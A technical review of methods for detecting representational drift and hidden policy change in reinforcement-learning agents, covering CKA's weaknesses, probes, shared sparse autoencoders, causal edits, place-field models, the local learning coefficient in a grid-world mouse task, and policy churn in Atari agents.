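CKA can also fall sharply when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a subset of the points far enough in one direction can greatly reduce the score. When they moved the features of one class in an image classifier further from the rest, CKA dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered features with over 90% accuracy. Moving the features of just one image among thousands far enough could also lower the score. In a game, an unusual screen that produces extreme activations might have the same effect.

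Davari and colleagues then retrained a network so that the CKA scores between its layers formed whatever pattern they chose, including the shapes of a carrot and a goblin. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. Because they manipulated the scores deliberately, the result doesn't show that ordinary training distorts CKA to the same degree, and they say they don't mean to cast doubt on the measure in general. They recommend using several measures together, including Procrustes distance.

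Using too few reference states can also inflate CKA. Two unrelated representations, each with 512 independent units of equal variance, have a CKA of about 0.5 when compared on 500 states. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the score for unrelated data tends toward 1 as units increasingly outnumber inputs, and recommends a debiased version that ranges from −1 to 1. However, a common form of debiasing can give very low scores to perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample only some of the units, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). This matters less for artificial agents than for brain recordings, because an experimenter can record an agent's whole layer.

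Noise can raise or lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that strong irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise raised the standard, biased score without any meaningful correspondence. Weak noise has little effect because CKA changes only with the square of a small disturbance, as *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) explains. For many units of equal variance, independent noise with a tenth of their standard deviation lowers CKA only to about 0.99.

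Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that CKA and squared Procrustes distance have no unbiased estimators. They studied an alternative that subtracts one similarity matrix from the other, without CKA's normalization. The square of this measure has an unbiased estimator, whose error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. They do not claim it is a better measure of similarity overall, and it still gives most weight to high-variance features.

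A CKA of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that an agent's representation has stayed the same in the ways that matter, and a low score is weak evidence that its behaviour has changed. Better measures may not show whether behaviour has changed either. Ding and colleagues found a set of models for which none of the similarity measures they tested predicted differences in accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance.

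### How large a difference counts

A similarity score has to be compared with a baseline. In animals, repeated recordings on the same day give a noise floor. A saved network usually produces almost identical activations for the same input, so simply repeating the measurement puts the floor near zero. This is misleadingly low because the score also depends on which reference states the experimenter chose. Repeating the comparison on fresh samples of states shows how much the score varies with that choice. Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating this variation for their distance by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly resampling the inputs and units already recorded. But they warn that bootstrapping is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, as it may well be for neighbouring checkpoints.

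Comparing agents trained from different random seeds gives a reference point for judging how much one agent has changed during training. Suppose an agent's early and late checkpoints have a CKA of 0.8. If separately trained agents with the same return also have a CKA of 0.8 with each other, the two checkpoints differ as much as separate agents do, whereas if those agents have a CKA of 0.3, the checkpoints differ much less. This comparison doesn't work for same-input cosine or per-unit correlation, because unit 17 in one agent has no particular relation to unit 17 in another.

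Untrained networks show how much similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier with a network that had memorized random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA scores with one another, even though their filters looked very different. A high score between two checkpoints of an agent is weak evidence of what training has preserved if an untrained copy scores almost as high.

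Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate the chance score by shuffling the rows of Y, so that each state's features are paired with those of a random other state. They repeat this K times and calculate

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

If none of 999 shuffled scores is as high as the real one, p is 0.001. This establishes only that the two representations are related, which is hardly in doubt for two checkpoints of one agent. A claim of drift needs evidence against the possibility that nothing has changed. Gröger and colleagues also show that reporting the best match among many pairs of layers inflates similarity. Reporting only the layer that changed most would exaggerate drift in the same way.

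### Frozen and retrained probes

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the features to test for one chosen piece of information, such as whether the goal is to the left. Similarity measures, by contrast, treat all features alike.

A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned at an early checkpoint, so it shows whether those weights can still decode the information. A retrained probe learns new weights at each checkpoint, so it shows whether the information is still there in any linear form. In the rotation example, a frozen probe that separates state A from state C by the sign of the first feature stops working, because that feature becomes 0 in both. A retrained probe separates them by the second feature. An experimenter can also use the agent's own readout as a frozen probe by attaching the old readout to the new features and counting how many actions change.

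Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small language model with a version trained with GRPO, using a test set of 400 prompts, half mathematics problems and half factual questions. Probes trained separately on each version distinguished the two groups perfectly, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.445. The information that separates the two groups was therefore still present after GRPO training, apparently in a different direction.

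A probe trained on random labels performed at chance, but a classifier that used only the words in the prompts was right 96% of the time, so the probes may have picked up vocabulary more than any difference in how the model handles the two kinds of question. With 1,024 features per layer and only 400 examples, many different directions could also separate the groups perfectly, so a low cosine between two probes may not mean that the representation rotated. Training probes on different samples from the same checkpoint would show how much they differ without any rotation. The difference between the two groups' average features doesn't depend on choosing among these directions, and it gave a similar cosine of 0.453, which makes a real change more likely.

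### Sparse autoencoders shared across checkpoints

A probe detects only the features an experimenter chooses to test for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers can often interpret these directions by looking at the inputs that activate them.

Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints are hard to compare because the order of entries in each dictionary is arbitrary. Entry 50 might respond to line breaks in one and to units of measurement in the other. The two autoencoders might also divide the same activity into different entries, so no reordering would match them exactly.

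Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by training one autoencoder for all checkpoints. They pool a layer's activations from the original language model and every reinforcement-learning checkpoint, then standardize them with a single mean and scale. For each standardized activation x̃, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc x̃ + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

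TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x̃. Du and colleagues then freeze the autoencoder and run every checkpoint's activations through it. Each entry corresponds to the same direction at every checkpoint, so they can define its drift as its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average in the original model.

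This average can miss a change. If an entry stops responding to one group of inputs and starts responding equally strongly to another group of the same size, its measured drift is zero. A rotation would produce measured drift even though the information was the same, because one entry would fade and another would grow. A feature that appears only in a late checkpoint may be too rare in the pooled data to get its own entry. Checking the reconstruction error separately for each checkpoint would help reveal this.

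### Changing a feature and watching the action

None of these methods shows that the agent uses the information they find. The direct test is to alter a feature while the network runs and see whether the action changes. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, reversing the sign of the small second feature would reverse every turn, while altering the large first feature would not change the agent's actions.

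Du and colleagues add the directions that training strengthened to the original model's activations, to test whether this reproduces the trained behaviour. They also remove features from the trained model, to test whether the behaviour depends on them. The control is to add random directions or remove comparable features, since any large enough disturbance can change a network's behaviour.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, combined CKA with causal tests on robot-control models, which learn mainly from demonstrations. In one model, π0.5, the representations of text changed far more between training stages than those of images. This model succeeded 96% of the time on one set of simulated tasks. Blocking its access to the image while it generated actions cut success to 4%. Blocking the text at that stage left success at 96.5%, which also showed that blocking as such does not break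 the model. The text still mattered earlier, since success fell to 11.5% when Shi and colleagues stopped images and text from interacting before the model began to generate actions. The size of a representational change was a poor guide to its role in choosing an action.

An edit can also push activations outside the network's normal range, so a changed action may reflect damage more than the feature's usual role. Small edits, or values copied from other real states, reduce this risk.

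Some internal measures, such as policy churn, feature rank, the share of dormant units and the local learning coefficient, do not match features between checkpoints. The table covers the methods that track or alter particular representations.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-input cosine, per-unit correlation | Change in the response to each state or in each unit | Whether the readout has compensated | Repeated measurement with new reference states; an untrained network for the baseline |
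| Similarity matrices, linear CKA | Change in how the layer arranges states relative to one another | Rotation; changes in low-variance features | Repeated measurement; other training seeds; an untrained network |
| Procrustes distance | Change that remains after the best rotation | Rotation; very small features, though fewer than CKA | Repeated measurement; other training seeds; an untrained network |
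| Frozen linear probe | Information that has moved from its old direction | Whether the information survives elsewhere | Fresh test states from the original checkpoint |
| Retrained linear probe | Loss of information that was linearly readable | Movement of the information; whether the agent uses it | Random labels; an untrained network; repeated fits to one checkpoint |
| Shared sparse autoencoder | Growth or decline of particular features | Features missing from the dictionary; changes that cancel in the average | Reconstruction error at each checkpoint; autoencoders trained from other seeds |
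| Causal edit | Whether a feature affects the action | Effects in untested states; backup routes in the network | Random edits of equal size; edits to features that should not matter |

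## Simulation experiments with navigating agents

In small simulated worlds, researchers can add noise to one copy of an agent and leave another unchanged, and if the world has few enough states, they can calculate regret exactly. Two studies used such worlds to examine navigating agents whose return had levelled off. One changed the agent's features and tested whether it could still find its reward. The other did not alter training and tracked how easily small changes to the weights would reduce the agent's performance.

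### An agent with movable place fields

*A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Reward Maximization* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) models a rodent learning to navigate to a reward. The model is meant to give a single explanation for three observations about place fields, the regions where individual place cells fire. During learning, the fields crowd around rewards and stretch against the direction of travel. Afterwards, they drift while the animal's behaviour stays stable. Most earlier models of drift left out policy learning, so this one is closer to an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent.

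In the simplest version, the agent moves left or right along a track that runs from −1 to 1. Each trial starts at −0.75 and lasts at most 100 steps, and the reward lies around 0.5. The agent receives its exact position x, and its features are bell-shaped bumps along the track:

φᵢ(x) = aᵢ² exp(−(x − cᵢ)² / 2sᵢ²).

Feature i responds most strongly at its centre cᵢ. Its width sᵢ sets how far the response extends, and its amplitude aᵢ sets how strong it is. Most simulations start with evenly spaced centres, widths of 0.1 and amplitudes of 0.5, which give each feature an initial activation of 0.25 at its centre and about 0.15 one width away.

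An actor and a critic share these features. The critic estimates the value of a position as a weighted sum, v(x) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(x). The actor uses other weights to score each direction and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. After each step, the agent calculates the *temporal-difference error*

δ = r + γv(x′) − v(x),

where r is the reward, x′ is the new position and γ is 0.9. Suppose the critic valued the old position at 0.50 and values the new one at 0.60, and the step earned no reward. Then δ = 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04, so the move turned out slightly better than expected. The critic raises its estimate for the old position, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the move there.

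The same error adjusts the features. For each amplitude, centre or width θᵢ, the change is

Δθᵢ = η δ (wᵢ + uᵢ) ∂φᵢ(x)/∂θᵢ,

where uᵢ is a similar term from the actor's weights and the learning rate η is 0.0001. The actor's and critic's own weights learn at a rate of 0.01, a hundred times faster. This difference matters for drift, because it gives the readouts time to adapt before a feature has moved far.

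The features change considerably as the agent learns the task. Those near the reward quickly grow stronger and move closer to it, while the agent still spends most of its time near the start. Later, the features near the start strengthen a little too. When Kumar and colleagues gave agents only 16 randomly placed features, the agents that could not adjust them levelled off at a return of 33 per trial, the lowest of any version. With more features, the advantage of adjusting them disappeared.

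A second agent, trained for comparison, learned a *successor representation*, which predicts the locations an agent will visit next. The two agents divided their time along the track similarly for most of training, but early on, one had its densest features near the reward and the other near the start. Because this difference is between agents trained in different ways, it is not evidence of drift in either. The second agent also did not use its successor features to choose actions.

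### Moving the features on purpose

Without added noise, the trained agent's return and features were extremely stable after trial 25,000, even though it still chose its moves at random according to the actor's probabilities. To produce drift, Kumar and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every feature's amplitude, centre and width at every time step. They tried noise levels from 0.000001 to 0.1 and concentrated on the range from 0.0001 to 0.001.

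Even the lowest noise level in that range is a substantial disturbance. At 50 steps per trial, for instance, the agent takes 8.75 million steps between trials 25,000 and 200,000. A feature's centre would typically wander 0.0001 × √8,750,000, or about 0.3, if nothing pulled it back. That is three times the feature's initial width. With noise of 0.001 it would wander about 3, more than the length of the track.

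Kumar and colleagues compared the agent's activity at trial 25,000 with its activity at later trials, up to trial 200,000. They measured the *population-vector correlation*, which compares each feature's activity across the track with its earlier activity, and so falls when individual features move. This correlation fell over time, and fell faster with more noise. They also compared similarity matrices, which changed too, but more slowly. Return stayed fairly stable throughout these trials. The preprint plots the correlations as curves averaged over ten random seeds and doesn't give their values in the text.

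The slower change in the similarity matrices suggests that features partly replaced one another. When one feature moves away from a stretch of track, another may move in, and neighbouring positions will still produce similar activity. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern in their brain-inspired network, but that network's objective was defined by those similarities. Kumar and colleagues' agent learned only from reward, and its training did not directly preserve the similarity matrix.

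The noise guaranteed that the features would move, so the informative result is that the agent kept earning its reward. However, "fairly stable" is a loose standard, and the agent's return became more variable as the noise increased. Kumar and colleagues also tracked return but didn't compare the agent's actions at each position. The agent gains little by visiting the track behind its starting point or beyond the reward, so its preferences there could have changed without affecting its return. The experiment therefore shows that the features changed substantially while return stayed roughly constant, but it doesn't establish that the agent's behaviour was strictly preserved.

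With noise of 0.0001 or 0.00025, features with small amplitudes changed the most. Those with large amplitudes were more stable and tended to have larger actor and critic weights. Their stability may come from the learning rule, which corrects each feature in proportion to wᵢ + uᵢ and so counteracts drift most strongly in the features that the agent relies on most. An average over all the features would make the agent's working representation look less stable than it was. With noise of 0.001, however, features with large amplitudes changed more.

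### Three controls

In the run without added noise, the agent's features barely moved after trial 25,000, even though it learned from its own random actions, which the theory suggests could cause drift. It is therefore not safe to assume that every agent drifts. The low learning rate for features may partly explain this result. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's linear network, drift grows with the cube of the learning rate, so if the same rule applied here, a rate 100 times lower would make drift a million times slower.

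The agent also has few ways to change its features without changing its output. Each feature is a single bump described by three numbers, so the features cannot rotate freely as they can in a linear network. The agent can offset a change in a feature's amplitude by adjusting its readout weights, but most other changes alter the output unless several features change together to compensate. Deep networks have much more freedom, and their hidden layers usually learn at the same rate as their readouts, so this small agent's stability is weak evidence of how much a deep agent would drift.

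In another control, Kumar and colleagues added the noise to the actor's and critic's weights instead of the features. Return, population-vector correlation and the similarity matrix changed at similar rates, so they found no range in which the features moved a lot while behaviour stayed stable. They conclude that drift in the brain more probably comes from the place fields themselves than from random choices of action. A simpler explanation for the difference is that noise in the actor's weights changes actions immediately, whereas the fast-learning readouts can compensate for slow movement in the features.

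This result limits how far the main experiment applies to deep agents. Noise in ordinary training affects every layer that learns, including the readout, so a deep agent would have a mixture of the two kinds.

When the noise in the features exceeded 0.001, it disrupted learning and return became very unstable. At extreme noise levels, the agent earned no reward, so its return stayed at zero and had very low variance. A test that measured only fluctuations in return would have classed this agent as stable.

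### Noise and new targets

The noise also helped agents adapt when the target moved. Kumar and colleagues moved it every 50,000 trials, from 0.5 to 0.0, then to 0.75, −0.25 and back to 0.5. They gave agents 128 features and averaged the results over 50 seeds. All the agents learned the first two targets equally well, but those without noise struggled with the other three, including the last, which they had already learned. Noise helped most at a level of 0.0005, and average return fell above 0.001.

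Noise had a similar benefit in a two-dimensional arena with an obstacle. In one version, the start and target stayed the same, but the obstacle moved after 50,000 trials and blocked the old route. Agents without noise didn't learn to get around it. Agents with a noise level of 0.00025 did best, followed by those with 0.0005, while 0.001 disrupted learning.

Return did not reveal this difference while the agents were learning the first target. The agent whose features kept changing performed as well as the one whose features stayed stable, but the stable one turned out to be less able to adapt. A stable representation is therefore a poor sign of an agent's health, at least in this model.

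It is less clear that drift itself produced the benefit. The noise was still on while the agents learned each new target, and it may have helped them escape poor solutions, which Kumar and colleagues call local minima. Agents without noise did seem to be stuck in them. Noise in the features also changes the actor's scores, so it may have made the agents explore more. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting the features drift, switching off the noise, and only then moving the target. If the benefit remained, the drifted features would be responsible.

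*A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Learning* (Kumar and Pehlevan, 2025) proposes testing biologically whether manipulating the rate of drift in place fields affects continual learning. In a related case, Si and Qin's recurrent networks learned new tasks while their representations of old ones drifted. But these networks were trained with supervision, so the result doesn't show whether an agent that learns from reward would also keep its old skills.

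### A mouse, some cheese and three plateaus

Kumar and colleagues had to add noise to make representations change much while reward was stable. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, looked for change in a deep network under ordinary training. Their agent is a mouse in a 13-by-13 grid. The border squares are walls, leaving an 11-by-11 area for the mouse and a piece of cheese. The mouse moves one square at a time and earns a discounted reward of 1 for reaching the cheese.

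The cheese appears anywhere at random in a fraction α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. With α = 0.68, it is in the corner in about a third of episodes. The agent is a 15-layer convolutional network followed by a small feedforward network, trained with REINFORCE without a baseline.

The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate each checkpoint's regret exactly, without sampling error that could obscure small changes.

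Training typically passed through three plateaus with rapid transitions between them. In the *coin-flip phase*, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese is. In the *corner phase*, it heads for the top-left corner by a shortest route and passes through the cheese on the way if it can. In the *cheese phase*, it goes straight to the cheese from any direction, which is optimal.

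The length of a plateau depends partly on how much the agent loses by staying on it. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, loses little from a detour and takes longer to leave the coin-flip phase. Elliott and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the time at which agents move from the coin-flip phase to the corner phase. According to this formula, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 delays the transition by about 1,000 gradient steps. A long plateau therefore doesn't mean that the agent has found the best policy. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the agent has no incentive to leave the corner phase. It learns to go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, which is an example of goal misgeneralization.

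### The local learning coefficient

Elliott and colleagues tracked the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), a measure of how complex a solution is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the parameters can give the same behaviour. For a solution w*, consider all the nearby weights whose regret exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to

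ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC.

With a single weight x and a regret of x², the regret is below ε when x lies between −√ε and √ε. That range has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the regret is x⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10, because x⁴ is flatter than x² near zero. When regret rises like x² in d independent directions, λ is d/2, and directions that don't affect regret add nothing. The LLC is therefore a kind of count of the directions in which changing the weights raises regret.

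Its importance comes from the *free-energy formula*. Imagine an ideal Bayesian learner that has seen n trajectories and spreads its belief over all possible weights. For a small region U around a solution w₀, the free energy is

Fₙ(U) = nGₙ(w₀) + λ(U) log n + smaller terms,

where Gₙ is the regret estimated from the n trajectories. In words, free energy is the amount of data times the regret, plus the complexity times the logarithm of the amount of data. The learner puts most belief in the region with the lowest free energy. Elliott and colleagues proved that this formula, already known for supervised learning, also holds for reinforcement learning under certain assumptions about the environment.

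The penalty for regret grows in proportion to the number of trajectories, n, but the penalty for complexity grows only in proportion to log n, so a simple policy can be favored at first and a complex one later. Suppose a simple policy has 0.05 more regret than a complex one and an LLC that is 100 lower. After 10,000 trajectories, the extra regret adds 500 to the simple policy's penalty and the lower LLC subtracts 100 × log 10,000, or about 921, so the simple policy is favored. After 100,000 trajectories, the figures are 5,000 and about 1,151, so the complex policy is favored. The switch happens at about 19,800 trajectories. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

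Real agents aren't ideal Bayesian learners, though. They follow a single path through the space of weights, and Elliott and colleagues say that how this path relates to the Bayesian theory is an open problem. Their experiment tests whether the same pattern appears anyway.

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a deep network exactly, so they estimated it by disturbing the network. Starting from a checkpoint w*, they let the weights take a random walk. Two forces restrain the walk, one toward lower regret and one back toward w*. The estimate is

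λ̂ = nβ × (average regret on the walk − regret at w*),

where nβ sets the strength of the pull toward lower regret. The November 2026 revision of the paper uses nβ = 1,000 and five walks of 6,000 steps each. With that setting, an estimate of 100 means that the walk raised regret by 0.1 on average. The result depends on settings that the researchers have to tune. If the noise is too strong, for example, the walk wanders so far that the policy is no better than a generic one.

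### Opposing steps

In the January 2026 version, Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC in 23 runs with α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose sharply, so the two curves looked like opposing staircases. They repeated the measurement using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The table gives the mean estimates, with the reported spread across runs in brackets.

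| Phase | What the mouse does | LLC estimate, normal mix of episodes | LLC estimate, cheese always in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | Moves up or left at random | 30.9 (3.4) | 44.6 (5.8) |
| Corner | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 106.8 (16.2) | 102.5 (34.1) |
| Cheese | Goes straight to the cheese | 561.5 (40.5) | 245.7 (149.2) |

With the normal mix of episodes, the estimate differs much more between phases than within each one. The order of the phases is also as expected, since going to the cheese requires the network to use the cheese's position and going to the corner mostly doesn't. The estimate would still add no information beyond regret if one were simply a rescaled version of the other. Elliott and colleagues tested this in 23 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 and rejected a linear relation between the two (p ≈ 0.0001). A curved relation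 remains possible, but changes within a single phase are better evidence that one can change without the other.

### Change on the final plateau

During both the corner phase and the cheese phase, the LLC estimate typically declined gradually while the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret the decline as training moving toward simpler representations of the same policy. That interpretation would fit the directed drift Ratzon and colleagues found in their simulations.

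The network's weights were still changing. Their overall size increased steadily throughout training, from about 70 to 77, without the steps or declines seen in the LLC estimate, so overall shrinkage of the weights cannot explain why the estimate fell.

The LLC estimate could also fall simply because the policy became more confident. The estimate measures how much regret rises when the weights are disturbed, and a more confident policy is harder to disturb. Suppose the mouse chooses between a right and a wrong move, and the right one leads by 5 points in the network's scores. A softmax gives the wrong move a probability of 0.67%. If a disturbance reduces the lead to 4, that probability rises by 1.13 percentage points, to 1.80%. With a lead of 8, the wrong move starts at 0.03%, and the same disturbance adds only 0.06 percentage points, about a twentieth as much. Going from a lead of 5 to a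 lead of 8 changes the policy very little, since the mouse makes the right move more than 99% of the time in both cases. But it could lower the LLC estimate substantially, even if the network still represented the grid in much the same way.

The LLC describes the geometry of regret around a set of weights, so a fall in the LLC doesn't directly measure a change in activations. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes each unit's response to a given input. The LLC can't detect this kind of drift, because the landscape around the new weights is a mirror image of the old one. Conversely, pushing an already silent unit further below its threshold leaves every activation unchanged but may lower the LLC estimate, because it makes the network harder to disturb. Finding out whether the features drifted in the cheese phase would require comparing activity on fixed reference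 states.

The mouse's actions also may not have stayed exactly the same. Elliott and colleagues assign a checkpoint to a phase if its policy is close enough to any policy that fits the phase's description. The cheese phase includes every optimal policy, so the mouse could switch between equally short routes without leaving the phase. Comparing action probabilities between checkpoints in all 14,520 states would show whether its actions changed, and is feasible in a world this small.

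A falling estimate also doesn't reliably indicate that a better policy will follow. The estimate falls in the corner phase, before the jump to the cheese phase, but it falls in the cheese phase too, when the mouse already has an optimal policy.

### States where regret is blind

The measurements with the cheese always in the corner come closest to detecting an unseen policy change. In those episodes, the corner policy and the cheese policy both take a shortest route to the same square, so both have zero regret. An observer who saw only those episodes would not notice the agent switching goals. Yet the mean LLC estimate more than doubled, from 102.5 to 245.7. In the January version, Elliott and colleagues took this as a sign that the LLC reflects changes in the underlying algorithm as well as in performance.

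The spread of 149 in the cheese phase weakens that claim. The estimates for many runs must have overlapped with those from the corner phase, so a single estimate would often not reveal which goal an agent had learned. The November revision omits the claim from its conclusion. An appendix reports that the transition often appears as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope, but that the estimates vary much more, within and between runs, than those made with the normal mix of episodes. Elliott and colleagues suggest that better settings for the estimator might reduce this variation.

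## Atari agents whose actions keep changing after scores level off

Elliott and colleagues' mouse could have switched between equally short routes on its final plateau without affecting its regret. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured such changes directly in agents that play Atari video games. They found that a single update often changes the agent's preferred action in a large share of states, even when its score has stopped improving. They called this *policy churn*.

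### Measuring policy churn

Schaul and colleagues define the change between two policies π and π′ in a state s as the probability that moves from some actions to others:

W(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|.

If an agent goes left with 70% probability before an update and 50% after it, W is 0.2. A *greedy* policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so W is 1 if that action changes and 0 if it doesn't. The average of W over states is then the share of states in which that action changes. The table shows an example with two actions.

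| State | Values before (left, right) | Values after (left, right) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.99, 1.00 | Switches to right |
| B | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.60 | Still left |
| C | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.41, 0.89 | Still right |
| D | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.55 | Still right |

The policy changed in one of four states, or 25%. The values in state A moved by only 0.01, while those in B moved by 0.1 without changing the action.

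Schaul and colleagues studied two agents on 15 Atari games. DoubleDQN is a version of DQN that corrects a tendency to overestimate values, and R2D2 is a larger agent that has a memory and learns from 192 copies of the game at once. Both compute training targets with a *target network*, an older copy of the main network. Comparing the two networks on stored experience when the copy is exactly one update old gives the churn from that update.

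On average, each update changed the agent's preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. An agent like DQN makes about 10 million updates, so at these rates its preferred action in a typical state changes around a million times. By contrast, a network learning to classify handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times over its entire training of 1,000 to 10,000 updates.

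Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000 updates, but the measured number is about one.

### Churn on a plateau

Late in training, when performance no longer changed, the best action still switched in about 5% of states per update. In Pong, the agent's play was arguably optimal by then. Because the states came from the agent's own experience, this is direct evidence of policy change that the scores don't reveal, at least over short intervals. However, the score curves are smoothed over 10 million frames, during which DoubleDQN makes about 625,000 updates. They show that the average score of many successive policies stayed level, but individual policies may not have been equally good.

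Schaul and colleagues attribute the combination of high churn and stable scores to the size of a policy's *null space*, their term for the set of policies that have the same value as that policy in every state. They tested this in Catch, a small game where a paddle has to catch a falling ball and the true value of every action can be calculated. Long after the agent had learned to play perfectly, churn was concentrated in states where the best actions were exactly tied, while actions that affected the outcome changed less and less often.

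Low churn can also accompany failure. In Freeway, one of three runs reached a high score, while the other two collapsed to zero and had much lower churn. In Pong, churn eventually seemed to decay when the agent stopped taking random actions. The game is nearly deterministic, so this fits the theoretical expectation that updates shrink without noise.

### Ruling out causes

Most of the changes were not switches between redundant actions. An Atari joystick has 18 possible inputs, and many of them do the same thing in a given game, but giving agents the full set in every game barely affected churn. When Schaul and colleagues added two copies of every action, for a total of 54, the switches didn't concentrate between copies of the same action. This is compatible with the result in Catch, because two different actions can be equally good in one state and not in another.

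Small gaps between action values contribute more to churn. Advantage Learning artificially lowers the values of inferior actions, which widens the gap between the best action and the rest, and this reduced churn substantially.

Changing data was not the main cause of the churn in the agent's actions. Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames, then froze a copy of its policy and used it to generate all further experience. A second copy kept learning from this experience, and its churn stayed high. Churn also stayed high when they replaced the learner's shifting targets with the returns that the frozen policy actually earned.

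The only change in these experiments that had a large effect was freezing all the hidden layers and training only the readout, which dramatically reduced churn. Training more layers raised it again, with the largest increase between one trainable layer and two. The researchers conclude that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a nonlinear network, in which each update can affect every state.

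Churn probably also occurs in agents that aren't value-based. In a preliminary test, Schaul and colleagues found comparable churn in an actor-critic agent. The churn fell to zero by the end of training, but only because the learning rate also fell to zero.

### How churn helps an agent explore

DQN agents usually take a small fraction of their actions at random, to try things their current policy wouldn't. In DoubleDQN the fraction is 1% for most of training. Schaul and colleagues found that stopping the random actions after the first 2% of training made little difference in many games, apparently because churn provided enough variety. They then removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by letting the target network choose the actions, since it changes only once every 120,000 frames, while the main network changes every 16. This sometimes lowered scores even when the agent still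 took random actions. When they removed the random actions as well, performance collapsed in most games.

Churn may explore differently from random actions. The next greedy action often undoes a random one, but a changed network can keep the agent on a different course for several steps. Churn also tends to favour actions the agent already rates almost as highly as the best one, which helps in games where a random action can be fatal. Churn alone doesn't always provide enough exploration, though, as R2D2 did worse without random actions in about half of the games despite its high churn.

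Exploration also seems to need much less churn than DQN produces. Choosing actions with a network refreshed only every 1,000 updates gave most of the exploration benefit. Advantage Learning, which has less churn, outperformed ordinary DoubleDQN when neither took random actions. Reducing churn might therefore improve learning without much loss of exploration.

### Value churn and the chain effect

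Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, studied the harm that churn can do. They define it as change in the network's output for inputs that were *not* in the batch it just trained on. *Value churn* is such a change in estimated values, and policy churn is the equivalent change in actions. For a small update on state s and action a, the value of another pair s̄, ā changes by approximately

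ΔQ(s̄, ā) ≈ α k δ,

where α is the learning rate, δ is the error at the trained pair, and k = ∇Q(s̄, ā)·∇Q(s, a) measures how much the two estimates depend on the same weights. In a lookup table, k is zero for different entries and there is no churn. In a network with α = 0.001, δ = 2 and k = 50, the untrained estimate moves by 0.1. That is enough to change the best action if its lead was smaller and the rival's value stayed put.

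These side effects can build on one another. In an actor-critic agent, updating the critic for some actions also changes its estimates for others, and the actor learns from those estimates. Updating the actor also changes its actions in other states, and the critic uses those actions to compute its next targets. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the *chain effect*. PPO has a related problem because its limit on changes in action probabilities covers only the states in the current batch. Later batches can push the policy past that limit in states it trained on earlier.

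Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For value churn, the penalty is

λ × average of [Qₜ(s̄, ā) − Qₜ₋₁(s̄, ā)]²

over a separate batch of experience, where λ sets its strength. Ideally, it would penalize the change that the next update is about to cause. Since that isn't yet known, CHAIN uses the change since the previous update instead.

On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, an ordinary DoubleDQN agent's preferred action changed in over 20% of states within 20 updates. CHAIN reduced both value churn and action changes and raised scores, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest. It also helped PPO agents with larger networks in simulated robot control. With networks four times the usual width, CHAIN raised the mean final return from 3,014 to 4,917 on a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid.

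A lower learning rate also reduces churn but is an unreliable substitute. Dividing the rate by ten cut the return of TD3, another actor-critic method, from 4,059 to 1,314 on a simulated walker, but halving DoubleDQN's rate improved its score in both games tested.

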